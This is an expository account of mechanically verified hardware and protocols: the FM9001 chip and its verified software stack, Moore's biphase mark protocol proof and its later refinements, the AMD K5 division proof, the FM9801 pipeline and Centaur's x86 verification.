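Brock and Hunt sent the design to LSI Logic at the end of July 1991, and the chips arrived about six weeks later. *The FM9001 Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1994) notes that, along with the netlist, they had to supply test inputs, simulation files and the assignment of signals to the package's pins. The proof does not cover these. If two pins were swapped, for example, the chip would fail in a computer even though all its gates worked.

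They had prepared for manufacturing faults. A chain connects the chip's latches so that a tester can shift values in and out, and the register file has its own test circuitry. Brock also wrote a program that simulates circuits with a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and he and Hunt often used it before verifying a circuit.

LSI Logic tested the chips after making them. Hunt then built a simple device to check the timing of the output signals. In 1992 Kenneth Albin built a single-board computer around the FM9001, with all its signals accessible to a logic analyzer, and ran several programs on it. In 1994 Lawrence Smith connected the chip to a commercial chip tester, a Tektronix LV500, for more thorough tests. By December 1994, when the full proof appeared as a report of 1,410 pages, more than two years of testing had revealed no flaws.

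These tests are most informative about the trusted base. A serious error in the translation to NDL, the gate models or the manufacturing process would probably have shown up in at least some of the programs. The tests add little evidence about the design's logic, because they covered only a tiny fraction of the states that the theorem covers.

We also can't tell from one chip how much the proof contributed. The FM9001 was small by commercial standards, and its designers simulated their circuits extensively to find mistakes before trying to prove anything. A careful team might have produced a working chip from such a design without a proof. Most of the testers also worked at Computational Logic, the company in Austin where Brock and Hunt developed the FM9001. Years of use by many unrelated customers would have been a harder test.

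### Piton, micro-Gypsy and Nim

Programmers rarely write a processor's instructions directly, and a correct processor will still execute the wrong instructions if the compiler produces them. Computational Logic therefore built a stack of verified software. *Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) presented the first version, which was based on the FM8502. Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, so the stack existed only as models and proofs until Moore adapted it to the FM9001 in 1991.

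The layer above the processor is Piton, an assembly language with subroutines, local variables, a stack and seven data types. Its assembler turns a Piton program and its data into the 32-bit words that go into the FM9001's memory. Moore proved, with help from Kaufmann, that running these words on the FM9001 gives the same results as Piton's interpreter. The theorem assumes that the program fits in memory and runs without error. Without the second assumption, the theorem would be hard to prove, because the processor does not distinguish between types such as integers and addresses. Applying the theorem to a particular program therefore requires showing that the program never causes an error.

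William Young's compiler translates micro-Gypsy, a small language related to Pascal, into Piton. In the 1987 plan, Bevier and colleagues gave the language seven kinds of statement and no way to run tasks in parallel. They proposed to verify only the code generator. An unverified preprocessor would translate source text into the form used in the proof. Flatau's *A Compiler for NQTHM* describes a second verified compiler, which translates a subset of Nqthm's own language into Piton.

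A correct compiler does not make a program correct, so the programs at the top of the stack need their own proofs. *A Mechanically Verified Application for a Mechanically Verified Environment* (Wilding, 1993) presents a Piton program that plays Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles. Depending on the version, the player who takes the last object wins or loses. For example, from piles of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move in either version is to take two from the first pile. Wilding proved that his program follows a winning strategy whenever one exists. He also proved limits on how many instructions each move takes and how large the program's stacks grow. His *Machine-checked real-time system verification* proves similar limits for several other programs, and also that those programs fit in the available memory.

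The Nim program ran on the manufactured FM9001. Wilding reports that the processor, the Piton compiler and the program all worked the first time without conventional testing, and adds that "we would have been surprised if any had not". The claim about testing is an exaggeration for the processor, because its designers had simulated it, LSI Logic had tested it, and Albin's computer had already run programs on it in 1992.

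### How the proofs fit together

Two of these theorems can be combined when the lower level of one is the upper level of the other. Let P be Piton's interpreter, F the instruction-level interpreter of the FM9001, and G the simulation of its gates, with the outside signals left out for brevity. The functions down₁ and down₂ translate a state to the next level down, and up₁ and up₂ translate it back. For a Piton program p running n steps, the two theorems are

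P(p, n) = up₁(F(down₁(p), k))

F(s, k) = up₂(G(down₂(s), c))

The second equation holds for every legal s, so it holds for down₁(p), the memory image that the assembler produces. Substituting it into the first gives

P(p, n) = up₁(up₂(G(down₂(down₁(p)), c)))

This equation relates Piton directly to the gates. The instruction set no longer appears in it, so a mistake in the manual for the FM9001's instructions could not make it false. Adding the compiler's theorem relates micro-Gypsy to the gates in the same way.

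The second equation applies only to legal FM9001 states, so the assembler must always produce one. The combined theorem still requires that the program run without errors and that nobody press reset for c cycles.

F must be exactly the same function in both equations. The FM8502 and the FM9001 are very similar, but they differ in when they increment a register that contains an address. Suppose register 1 contains 500, and an instruction takes both operands from memory at the address in register 1, with the first operand also calling for the register to be incremented by one. The FM8502 increments the register at the end of the instruction, so it reads address 500 twice. The FM9001 increments it right after reading the first operand, so it reads 500 and then 501. Because of such differences, Moore had to change the part of his assembler that generates code and verify it again. The theorem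 about the micro-Gypsy compiler mentions only Piton, so it was unaffected.

### The operating system that stayed outside

Bevier (1987), in *A Verified Operating System Kernel*, presented Kit, a kernel written in machine code that runs a fixed number of tasks on one processor. Its verified services include scheduling, error handling, and communication among tasks and with outside devices. The plan of the same year put the operating system between the micro-Gypsy compiler and the FM8501, but Bevier had written Kit for TM, the machine that existed only as a specification. TM has the interrupts and protected mode that the FM8501 lacked, and it divides its memory into sixteen segments, one for the operating system and one for each of up to fifteen tasks. Bevier and colleagues expected to write the next verified operating system for a successor to the FM8501.

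The FM9001 turned out not to be a suitable successor. Its instruction-level interpreter takes only a state and a number of steps, so it cannot represent an interrupt from a keyboard or disk, and the machine has no protected mode. Kit's theorem therefore still ends at TM's interpreter and cannot be joined to the hardware theorem, which starts from the FM9001's interpreter, by the substitution that connects Piton to the gates.

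Accounts of the stack differ on whether the Kit kernel belongs to it. A University of Texas note on the 1989 special issue lists Kit among the stack's four verified components. In that issue, however, Bevier's *Kit and the short stack* (1989) discusses only the place that Kit "could occupy". Brock and Hunt's 1994 list of the software on the FM9001 does not include an operating system. Kit was most likely never joined to the stack, and the verified programs ran on the FM9001 one at a time, without an operating system.

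## The biphase mark protocol: proving that two clocks can communicate

The verified programs on the FM9001 all depended on one processor. Under a NASA contract, Computational Logic also worked on machines that keep running when one of their processors fails. These machines have several processors that do the same work and compare results, but a faulty processor can send different values to different neighbours.

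Bevier and Young used Nqthm to verify an algorithm for Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting working processors to agree on a value when another processor may be faulty. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had published the algorithm in 1980. Suppose processor A has to pass a bit to processors B, C and D, but A is faulty and sends 1 to B and C and 0 to D. Each of the three passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has. They all have two 1s and a 0, so they all settle on 1. If instead A works and sends 1, but C is faulty, B receives a 1 from both A and D, so its majority is 1 whatever C sends.

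Bevier and Young also specified four microprocessors that carry out the algorithm. Moore then designed a circuit for such a processor in Brock and Hunt's hardware language, which DUAL-EVAL simulates, and proved that the design meets the specification. The aim was to verify a chip all the way from the journal article to the netlist.

The specification, however, had the four processors working in lockstep on one clock. The machine was designed to survive single faults, but a failure of that clock could stop all four processors. If each processor has its own clock instead, one may read a wire while another is changing it. Moore's short note *The Correctness of Biphase Mark Protocol* describes a verified protocol for processors with separate clocks as a necessary step towards a verified system with several processors. In *A Formal Model of Asynchronous Communication*, Moore (1993) modelled the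 problem and proved that an existing protocol solves it.

### A signal that includes its own clock

Two clocks never tick at exactly the same rate. Suppose the sender holds the wire high for a 1 and low for a 0. A run of 10,000 ones is one long high signal, and a receiver whose clock runs fast by one part in 10,000 will count 10,001 ones.

The biphase mark protocol avoids this by changing the signal at the start of every bit, which lets the receiver restart its count. It was the standard for single-density floppy disks, and Ethernet uses a variant called Manchester. Each bit takes up a cell, which lasts a fixed number of the sender's clock cycles and has two parts. In the first part, the mark, the signal flips from its value just before the cell. In the second part, the code, the signal flips back if the bit is 1 and stays the same if the bit is 0.

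For example, take the message 1011, with one cycle for the mark and two for the code. The wire is high (H) before the message begins:

| Bit | Signal before the cell | Mark | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | L | H H |
| 0 | H | L | L L |
| 1 | L | H | L L |
| 1 | L | H | L L |

To decode this, the receiver waits for the signal to change, then compares its new value with its value two cycles later. The first change is to low, and two cycles later the signal is high, so the bit is 1. The next change is also to low, but two cycles later the signal is still low, so the bit is 0. The last two cells both go from high to low, so both bits are 1.

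The receiver waits for a new edge after each bit, so clock errors do not build up from one bit to the next. The clocks only have to agree from when the receiver detects an edge until it takes the sample.

### Three passes from one clock to the other

To state that the protocol works, Moore first had to define what a receiver with its own clock can read. *A Formal Model of Asynchronous Communication* (Moore, 1992), the longer NASA version of the paper, presents this as a programming exercise. The exercise is to write a simulator that sends a message over the wire, decodes it and returns "true" if the message arrived intact, and then to prove that the simulator returns "true" for all possible inputs.

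The central function, async, turns the signals the sender puts on the wire into the signals the receiver reads. It works in three passes.

1. The first pass blurs the edges. A real voltage takes time to change and may swing back and forth before it settles, so the model marks the whole sender's cycle in which a change occurs as uncertain.
2. The second pass re-times the signals for the receiver's clock. It works out which of the sender's cycles overlap each of the receiver's cycles. If they all have the same definite signal, the receiver reads that signal. Otherwise the reading is uncertain.
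3. The third pass settles the uncertain readings with an oracle, which gives high or low for each of them.

In an example of Moore's, the sender's cycle lasts 100 time units and the receiver's 87, and the receiver's clock first ticks 75 units after the first signal arrives:

| Stage | Signals |
|---|---|
| What the sender writes | H H L L L H H H |
| After pass 1 | H H ? L L ? H H |
| After pass 2 | H ? ? L ? ? ? H |
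| One possible result of pass 3 | H H H L H L H H |

The receiver's fifth cycle runs from 423 to 510. It overlaps the sender's fifth cycle (400 to 500), which is low, and its sixth (500 to 600), which is uncertain, so the reading is uncertain. The receiver's sixth cycle lies within the sender's sixth, and the receiver's seventh begins there too, so one edge makes three readings uncertain. With five uncertain readings, there are 32 possible results. In the one shown, the receiver reads high, low and high again where the sender changed only once, from low to high.

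The large difference between the clocks only makes the example easier to follow. Moore gives a second example with two 20 MHz clocks that differ by four parts in a million, and the result of pass 2 is exactly the same.

The model also shows why practical cells must be longer than three cycles. The first cell above is L H H. Both the L and the first H differ from the signal before them, so pass 1 turns the cell into ? ? H. If the oracle resolves both unknowns to high, the cell becomes H H H and the edge disappears. This can happen even when the two clocks are identical and tick at the same moments.

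### The theorem

Moore's main theorem is about cells of 18 cycles, with 5 for the mark and 13 for the code. The receiver takes its sample 10 of its own cycles after it notices the edge. Let m be the message, w and r the cycle times of the sender and the receiver, ts the time at which the first signal arrives, tr the time of the receiver's first tick from then on, and o the oracle. Leaving out the idle signals before and after the message, the theorem is

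recv(length(m), 10, async(send(m, 5, 13), ts, tr, w, r, o)) = m

provided that ts ≤ tr < ts + w and

17/18 ≤ w/r ≤ 19/18

The theorem holds for messages of any length, every oracle, any constant delay along the wire and any offset between the clocks, but the receiver must know how many bits to expect. All times are non-negative integers because Nqthm has no real numbers. This is not a limitation in practice, since the unit of time can be arbitrarily small.

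The condition on w/r allows the clocks to differ by about 5.6%. Moore cites typical clocks with errors of less than 15 microseconds per second, so ordinary hardware easily meets the condition.

The proof is by induction on the length of the message, as for the adder, but the theorem is not general enough for the induction. It assumes that the wire starts steadily high, but in the middle of a message the receiver has just sampled one cell, and the next edge is blurred and may be rising or falling. Moore needed a lemma that described this situation and would still hold after one more cell. He calls finding it the most creative part of the proof, and attributes the difficulty to the mathematics rather than to Nqthm.

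### The sampling inequality

The induction step has to show that the receiver samples in the right place. If the bit is 1, the signal changes again in the middle of the cell, and the receiver encounters four stretches: uncertain readings from the opening edge, stable readings in the mark, uncertain readings from the middle edge, and stable readings in the code. The sample has to come from the last stretch.

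Let e be the number of uncertain readings left from the opening edge when the receiver notices it, including the current one. Let s₁ be the length of the stable stretch in the mark, q the number of uncertain readings around the middle edge, and s₂ the length of the stable stretch in the code, all in the receiver's cycles. A sample taken d cycles after the receiver notices the edge is safe if

e + s₁ + q ≤ d < e + s₁ + q + s₂

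The sample comes too early if the left half fails and too late if the right half fails. A cell for a 0 has no middle edge to avoid.

For the 18-cycle version, Moore's bounds are 0 to 3 for e, 1 to 4 for s₁, 1 to 3 for q and 9 to 12 for s₂. The largest possible value on the left is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the smallest on the right is 0 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 11. Since d must be at least 10 and less than 11, this proof works only for a sampling distance of 10.

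The same calculation for two conventional versions, in which the mark and the code are equally long, gives the following:

| Cell | Mark and code | Largest left side | Sampling distance | Smallest right side | Does the inequality hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 cycles | 5 + 13 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | 10 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 | Yes |
| 32 cycles | 16 + 16 | 3 + 15 + 3 = 21 | 23 | 0 + 12 + 1 + 12 = 25 | Yes |
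| 16 cycles | 8 + 8 | 3 + 7 + 3 = 13 | 11 | 0 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | No |

The 32-cycle version therefore works too, as long as w/r is within 1/32 (about 3.1%) of 1. For the 16-cycle version both halves of the inequality fail. (Moore prints a sampling distance of 12 in this inequality, though he gives 11 in the text, but both halves fail with either number.)

This was awkward, because the Intel 82530, a commercial communications chip, uses the 16-cycle version. Moore assumed that the chip worked, and he found no reasonably close clock rates for which the 16-cycle version failed in his model. The weakness may lie in the method, which adds up worst cases that cannot all happen together. This is sound, but it can fail to verify a design that works. For instance, a reading spoiled by the opening edge cannot also count as a stable reading of the mark, so e and s₁ cannot both be at their maximum.

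### Effort, and an experiment at the limits

Moore gave Nqthm 53 definitions and 208 theorems, about half of which are elementary facts about arithmetic and lists. Nqthm processed them all in about twelve minutes on a Sun workstation. Moore spent about a month on the general theory of async, which contains rules for how each pass transforms a stretch of constant signal and the joins between stretches. Most of these rules do not involve biphase mark, so they could be used for other protocols.

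Since async is a program, Moore could also run it. He kept the sender's cycle time at 100 and raised the receiver's in steps of 1. The receiver first misread the opening bit at a cycle time of 143, when one choice of offset and oracle turned the message 1011 into 0111. He conjectured that the 18-cycle version tolerates clock ratios almost 30% away from 1, and called his theorem "very weak" compared with what is true in the model.

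At a clock rate of 20 MHz, the 18-cycle version sends about 1.1 million bits per second, compared with 625,000 for the 32-cycle version. Part of this gain comes from the short mark, which requires a wire that can carry faster changes than the cell's length suggests.

### What the model leaves out

Moore leaves it to engineers to judge whether the model is accurate enough for their purposes, and he lists several omissions:

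- Clock jitter. Both clocks tick at perfectly regular intervals, while the intervals of real clocks vary slightly. Moore expected that a proof with jitter would be more tedious but would still go through.
- Metastability. A circuit that reads a voltage between high and low can stop behaving digitally for a while. In the model such a reading always gives a definite high or low. No digital circuit removes the problem completely, and Moore used Nqthm to prove, in a logic with extra signal values, that a perfectly reliable edge detector for such signals is impossible.
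- Noise, reflections and distortion. An edge affects only the cycle in which the sender makes it. Moore admits that this omission may be misguided, since some protocols exist precisely to overcome noise.
- Two-way traffic. The model turns one stream of signals into another, so it cannot represent a conversation in which the timing of a reply matters.

The last omission matters most for the original purpose, because the four processors have to exchange values. Moore wrote that a verified network of Byzantine processors with separate clocks remained "a significant challenge" even with all of these pieces. His functions send and recv are also specifications. He explained how to design circuits for them and verify those circuits separately, but did not do so in the paper.

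### A model with jitter, and an answer for 16 cycles

Vaandrager and de Groot dropped two of Moore's assumptions in *Analysis of a Biphase Mark Protocol with Uppaal and PVS*, first released in 2004. Each clock in their model can tick at any time between min and max after its previous tick, which allows for jitter. After each edge the wire is unreliable for a period called edgelength, which can be longer than a clock cycle.

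Vaandrager and de Groot described the system as seven small automata. One of them picks random bits, compares them with the decoder's output and enters an error state if they differ. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, decides within a second whether the error state is reachable, but only for one set of parameter values at a time. By trying many sets and replaying the runs that failed, they found three kinds of failure and, for each, a condition that rules it out. Here mark and cell are lengths in clock cycles, and sample is the sampling distance.

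- The receiver misses the opening edge. A slow receiver may sample just before the new signal settles, and next just after the signal has changed back. This cannot happen if mark·min > 2·max + edgelength.
- The receiver samples too early. The middle edge may come as late as mark·max and takes another edgelength to settle, while a fast receiver begins its sampling cycle after (sample − 1)·min. The condition is (sample − 1)·min > mark·max + edgelength.
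- The receiver samples too late. It may take two slow cycles to notice the opening edge once the signal has settled, and by then a fast sender may be well into the cell. The condition is cell·min > (sample + 2)·max + edgelength.

To compare versions, set edgelength equal to max, which is close to Moore's assumption, and divide each condition by max. Each one then requires the ratio min/max to be above a certain value, and a version works if the ratio exceeds all three:

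| Version | Not missing the edge | Not too early | Not too late | Ratio must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cycles (8 + 8, sample at 11) | 0.375 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| 32 cycles (16 + 16, sample at 23) | 0.188 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 18 cycles (5 + 13, sample at 10) | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| 14 cycles (7 + 7, sample at 10) | 0.429 | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.929 |

The 16-cycle version works in this model provided the shortest tick is more than 90% as long as the longest. For the 18-cycle version, the limit corresponds to cycle times of about 138 and 100, close to the 143 and 100 at which Moore's experiment first failed.

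The same reasoning settles the question in Moore's own model, where the clocks are regular and an edge lasts one cycle of the sender's clock. For the 16-cycle version, the second condition becomes 10r > 9w and the third becomes 15w > 13r. Both hold whenever the cycle times differ by less than 10%. Moore's proof therefore failed because its bounds were too crude, not because of the design.

Whether this result applies to actual chips depends on how they read the signal. Vaandrager and de Groot believe that their model matches the Intel 82530. It does not describe how a similar chip, the AMD 85C30, continually adjusts its receiving clock to the signal's edges. They point out that real clocks are so accurate that the ratio hardly matters in practice. Slow edges limit speed more seriously. In the model, the 14-cycle version tolerates nearly the same distortion from slow edges as the 16-cycle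 version and sends bits 14% faster.

### From 4,313 proof steps to five invariants

Uppaal cannot show that the three conditions are sufficient for every choice of numbers, since there are infinitely many choices. Vaandrager and de Groot translated the automata into PVS to prove the general case. The proof uses 37 invariants, which are statements that are true in every state the system can reach. Each invariant needs a proof that no step can make it false.

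They already had a proof on paper, but one of its invariants was too weak, and they found the missing condition only after studying the unfinished PVS proofs for a few days. The first complete version took 4,313 proof steps. Many of those steps came from exploring how to do the proof. The proof of one invariant went from 179 steps to 59 once they automated the routine parts, and then to 5 once they knew which facts it needed.

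Brown and Pike (2006), in *Easy Parameterized Verification of Biphase Mark and 8N1 Protocols*, reduced the labour much further with SAL, a tool that combines model checking with an SMT solver. SAL uses a stronger form of induction: to prove that a property holds in the next state, it can assume that the property holds in several earlier states, not only the last one. This rules out many situations that never occur. The SMT solver also makes it possible to represent time as a real number.

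The user still has to supply invariants, but SAL proves each one automatically or returns a counterexample that suggests what is missing. Brown and Pike needed five invariants. The main one lists seven situations that the sender and receiver can be in together. Brown and Pike built this list by adding a situation whenever SAL found one that was missing. Their proofs took a few seconds. They report that PVS took about five hours just to check Dang Van Hung's proof of the protocol.

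These figures somewhat overstate the difference between the tools. Brown and Pike came last and could build on earlier analyses of the protocol, while Moore spent his month on a theory meant for reuse. Brown and Pike's model is also narrower in some respects. It gives the sender's clock a constant period and counts any jitter as part of the signal's settling time. It also makes the two halves of a cell equally long, so the 18-cycle version would require a small change.

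In their main proof, Brown and Pike fixed the numbers for 32-cycle cells. At a referee's suggestion, they also proved a version in which these numbers can vary, though one then has to work out the permitted clock error by hand. They do not mention the 16-cycle version, but the general result covers it. With half-cells of 8 cycles, a sample at 11 and one cycle for the signal to settle, their conditions allow an error of just under one sixth in the receiver's timing. This agrees with Vaandrager and de Groot's conclusion that the design is sound.

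With a few changes to the model, Brown and Pike also verified 8N1, a common protocol for serial ports. It sends eight data bits between a start bit and a stop bit, and the receiver can adjust its timing only once in every ten bits. The proof exposed an error in a chip maker's published guidelines, which left out the delay before the receiver notices the start bit. The guidelines allowed clocks to differ by 2% when the signal is stable for only half of each bit, but in that case even perfect clocks are not good enough. For a signal that is stable for three quarters of each bit, the guidelines allowed 3.3%, but the correct limit is just under 2%.

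Brown and Pike (2007), in *Temporal Refinement Using SMT and Model Checking*, later split the 8N1 proof into two parts. They used an ordinary model checker to verify a finite model in which only the order of events matters, then used SAL to show that clocks within the permitted limits produce events in that order. The finite model can be combined with models of ordinary digital circuits, which was the step still missing between Moore's send and recv and a complete machine.

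### Proofs about an adversary

Proofs about higher-level protocols often concern an attacker. In October 2025, the messaging service Signal announced the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet and machine-checked proofs about it. This addition to Signal's protocol keeps replacing the encryption keys during a conversation, using methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It is designed to provide forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. It is also designed to provide post-compromise security, which means that the thief loses access to later messages once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

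In proofs of this kind, an attacker takes the place of Moore's oracle. The oracle only determines how uncertain readings turn out, but the attacker can usually read, change, replay or block anything on the network. The attacker still cannot break the encryption without the key. Moore's theorem shows that every message arrives unchanged, whereas a secrecy theorem only limits what the attacker can learn, so it would still be true if the attacker blocked every message.

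## Commercial processors: from the Pentium division bug to x86 and Arm

The FM9001 was a small processor whose designers built it in order to verify it. Commercial processors are much larger, and their designs keep changing until shortly before manufacture. Their makers relied mostly on testing until 1994, when users of Intel's Pentium discovered that it sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up each digit of a quotient in a table, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Few divisions use those entries, so Intel's tests had missed the error. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. According to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) of Intel, formal verification of arithmetic circuits has been a focus at the company ever since.

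### The K5 division proof

Intel's competitor AMD was developing the K5, its first processor in the Pentium's class. The K5 divides with a microcode program of 32 assignments, mostly additions, subtractions and multiplications. Thomas Lynch of AMD, who had designed the algorithm, worked with Moore and Kaufmann to check its correctness in ACL2. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) describes the result.

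The program works on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each consists of a sign, a significand (a number from 1 up to but not including 2) and a power of 2. Most quotients, such as 1/3, have infinitely many binary digits, so the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires the result that one would get by rounding the exact quotient. The theorem is

divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)

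for all numbers p and d with 64-bit significands and 15-bit exponents, as long as d is not 0. The mode gives the direction of rounding and the precision of the result, up to 64 bits.

The program has four stages:

1. It looks up a rough value x for 1/d in a table with 128 entries.
2. It improves x twice, each time replacing it with x·(2 − x·d).
3. It multiplies p by x and rounds the product to 24 bits, which gives the first "digit" of the quotient. It subtracts the digit times d from p and repeats the process with the remainder until it has four digits.
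4. It adds up the digits, starting with the smallest, and rounds the sum.

Dividing 22 by 7 illustrates the third stage in decimal, using 0.14 to approximate 1/7. The first digit is 22 × 0.14 = 3.08, which we round up to 3.1. The remainder is 22 − 3.1 × 7 = 0.3. The second digit is 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042, which leaves a remainder of 0.006, and the third is 0.006 × 0.14 = 0.00084. The digits add up to 3.14284, while 22/7 is 3.142857 to six places. The remainders are exact, so the true quotient always equals the sum of the digits found so far plus the last remainder divided by 7.

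The error bound starts with the table, where each entry v serves all significands d in an interval of length 1/128. Because v·d increases with d, checking the two ends of the interval is enough to show that v·d is within 3/512 of 1 throughout. ACL2 checks the whole table this way in about a hundredth of a second. A missing entry like the Pentium's would make the check fail.

The second stage squares the error. If x = (1 − ε)/d, then x·d = 1 − ε, and the new value is

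x·(2 − x·d) = (1 − ε)(1 + ε)/d = (1 − ε²)/d

The table's error of at most 3/512 is about 2^−7.4, so two improvements would reduce it to about 2^−29.7. The hardware also rounds intermediate results to 32 bits. Allowing for this, Moore and colleagues proved that the final relative error is below 2^−28 and that x never exceeds 1/d in size. From these bounds they derived that each nonzero digit's exponent is at least 23 lower than the previous digit's, and that every remainder fits into 64 bits, so the subtractions are exact.

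A very accurate sum can still round the wrong way. For example, 2.5000001 should round to 3, the nearest whole number. But if an earlier step drops the final digits, the result is 2.5, a tie, which the usual rule rounds to the even number 2. The K5 avoids this with "sticky" rounding, which sets the last bit it keeps to 1 whenever it drops anything other than zeros. The later rounding then depends only on the leading digits and on whether what follows them is positive, negative or zero. The fourth digit only approximates what remains after the first three, but it has the right sign and is small enough to affect the rounding in the same way as the exact value.

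ACL2 takes about two hours to replay the proof on a Sun workstation. Moore replayed it several times after corrections to the description of the hardware, without finding a bug. Much of the work went into a library of hundreds of lemmas about rounding that other projects could reuse. Moore's page *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* calls these lemmas "floating-point folklore".

The theorem assumes that the adder, multiplier and rounding circuit work as specified. It also leaves out infinities, signed zeros and the codes for invalid results, which AMD tested exhaustively. The division proof confirmed a program that was already correct, but *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5* reports that AMD changed the K5's square root program as a result of Russinoff's analysis. For a later AMD processor, the K7, Russinoff verified multiplication, division and square root at the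 register-transfer level, the same level as the FM8501's implementation model.

### FM9801: many instructions at once

The K5 proof covers one program that computes one result. The rest of a fast processor is harder to specify because it works on many instructions at once. Jun Sawada and Warren Hunt designed the FM9801 to study this problem. It can have fifteen instructions in progress, start them out of program order, and predict which way a branch will go before it has the data to decide.

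Consider a processor of this kind running four instructions. At one moment their progress might be as follows:

| Instruction | Progress | What the registers show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load R1 from memory | Waiting for memory | Old R1 |
| 2. Set R2 to R3 + R4 | Sum ready, but held back | Old R2 |
| 3. Jump if R1 is 0 | Waiting for R1 | No change |
| 4. Set R5 to R2 + 1 | Result ready, on the guess that instruction 3 doesn't jump | Old R5 |

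The processor keeps finished results in a reorder buffer and writes them to the registers in program order. If instruction 3 does jump, the processor discards the result of instruction 4. For now, the program counter points to instruction 5, while the registers are still as they were before instruction 1. The specification never produces this combination because it executes one instruction at a time. The processor and the specification may not match for millions of cycles, so a theorem like the FM8501's, which compares them after each instruction, cannot work.

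Sawada and Hunt compare only flushed states, in which no instruction is partly complete. If the hardware starts in a flushed state s and is in another one after n cycles, there must be a number of instructions m such that

visible(hardware(s, n)) = specification(visible(s), m)

where visible keeps only what a programmer can see. For the FM8501, a function computed the clock cycles from the instructions. Here a function computes the number of instructions from the hardware's run, leaving out those the processor began on a wrong guess.

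External interrupts complicate this further. The specification doesn't determine which instruction an interrupt should stop, and the same hardware may stop at a different one if memory is slower. The theorem therefore requires that some run of the specification take the interrupt at the same instruction as the hardware.

The theorem also assumes that no program overwrites its own instructions between two flushed states, because the hardware may already have fetched the old version. The FM8501's theorem did not need this restriction. A separate proof is needed to rule out designs that get stuck forever, since they would never reach a second flushed state and so could satisfy the theorem without finishing an instruction.

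The theorem compares only flushed states, but its proof has to follow everything the machine does between them. Sawada's *Verification Scripts for FM9801 Pipelined Microprocessor Design* therefore introduces a trace table, which records the instructions as they pass through the machine and makes it possible to state invariants relating the hardware to the specification. For example, one invariant is that when an instruction writes its result, the registers match what the specification would have at that point in the program.

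Proving this about the registers requires knowing that the reorder buffer contains correct results, which requires another invariant about the units that calculate them, and so on. Sawada and Hunt kept adding invariants until they could prove that every clock cycle preserved the whole set. They wrote the two models in a month, but the project took about 15 person-months. Proofs of invariants make up more than half of the ACL2 scripts. They found 14 faults that simulation had missed, including one that appeared only when seven instructions started with a particular timing and memory was unusually slow.

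The FM9801 was a model of a processor's organization and, unlike the FM9001, didn't extend down to a netlist that a factory could use. It had only eleven classes of instruction. A complete proof of a commercial chip would need to cover both the organization and the netlist, for far more instructions.

### How Centaur divided the work

Intel introduced the x86 instruction set, which other companies also use, as a 16-bit design, and it has grown since then. An instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, and Centaur Technology, a processor company in Austin, counted about 3,400 instruction variants. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) explains how the company verified its designs by splitting each instruction's path into parts.

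The processor first decodes the bytes into an instruction. It then translates the instruction into micro-operations, simpler steps that its circuits can perform directly. For complicated instructions, some of these come from a microcode memory. Each part has its own theorem:

- The decoder produces the instruction, or the error, that the x86 specification gives for those bytes.
- The micro-operations together have the effect that the x86 specification gives for the instruction.
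- The execution circuits produce the result that each micro-operation's own specification gives.

The verifiers can join the last two theorems because both contain the specification of a micro-operation, just as the hardware theorem and the Piton theorem both contain the FM9001's interpreter.

Centaur's tools translate the engineers' SystemVerilog code into ACL2 functions, which the verifiers can run or reason about. Another tool, GL, simulates these functions with variables in place of some or all of the bits. For instance, an ordinary simulation of the FM8501's selector computes one output bit for particular values of a, b and c, while a symbolic simulation gives the formula "a if c is 1, otherwise b", which covers all eight cases. GL then compares this formula with the specification, often using a SAT solver. ACL2 has verified GL, and a checker examines the solver's proofs, so the verifiers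 don't have to trust either GL or the solver blindly.

This automation handles about nine tenths of the micro-operations. The rest, including division, square root and floating-point addition and multiplication, need a person to split the problem into cases or find an invariant. ACL2 then proves that the pieces together imply the full theorem. For its latest project, Centaur had proved about 600 micro-operations correct.

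### One x86 instruction from bytes to result

SHRD, "shift right double", shifts one register to the right and fills the gap with bits from another. Goel and colleagues use the version that shifts the 64-bit register RCX by a number given in the instruction and fills the gap from RDX. In their example, RCX contains 0123456789ABCDEF in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, and the last four digits of RDX are 7788. A shift by 16 bits moves everything four digits to the right, so the result should be 77880123456789AB.

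Centaur's processor has no single circuit for this. It uses fourteen micro-operations, not counting those that only set flags. The main ones are:

| Step | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Copy RCX and the shift amount to internal registers | 0123456789ABCDEF and 16 |
| Make a mask with 16 ones at the right-hand end | 000000000000FFFF |
| Use the mask to select the last 16 bits of RDX | 0000000000007788 |
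| Shift the copy of RCX right by 16 | 00000123456789AB |
| Shift it back left by 16, which leaves zeros at the end | 0123456789AB0000 |
| Combine this with the selected bits of RDX | 0123456789AB7788 |
| Rotate right by 16, so the last four symbols move to the front | 77880123456789AB |
| Copy the result to RCX | 77880123456789AB |

The program makes the mask by shifting 64 ones to the right by 64 − 16 = 48 places, a distance it gets by negating 16 and keeping the last six bits. Its last step ORs a register with itself, which leaves the value unchanged. Microcode programmers choose such roundabout operations because they may be faster, or because the processor can reorder them more freely. For a shift by 0, the program jumps to a routine that does nothing.

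Verifying the instruction first requires a legal encoding of it. Centaur's framework finds one by giving the SAT solver the claim that every instruction of this form causes an error. The claim should be false, and the solver's counterexample is a legal instruction. The verifiers then replace the instruction's shift amount with a variable and run the decoder and translator models to find out which micro-operations the design would issue.

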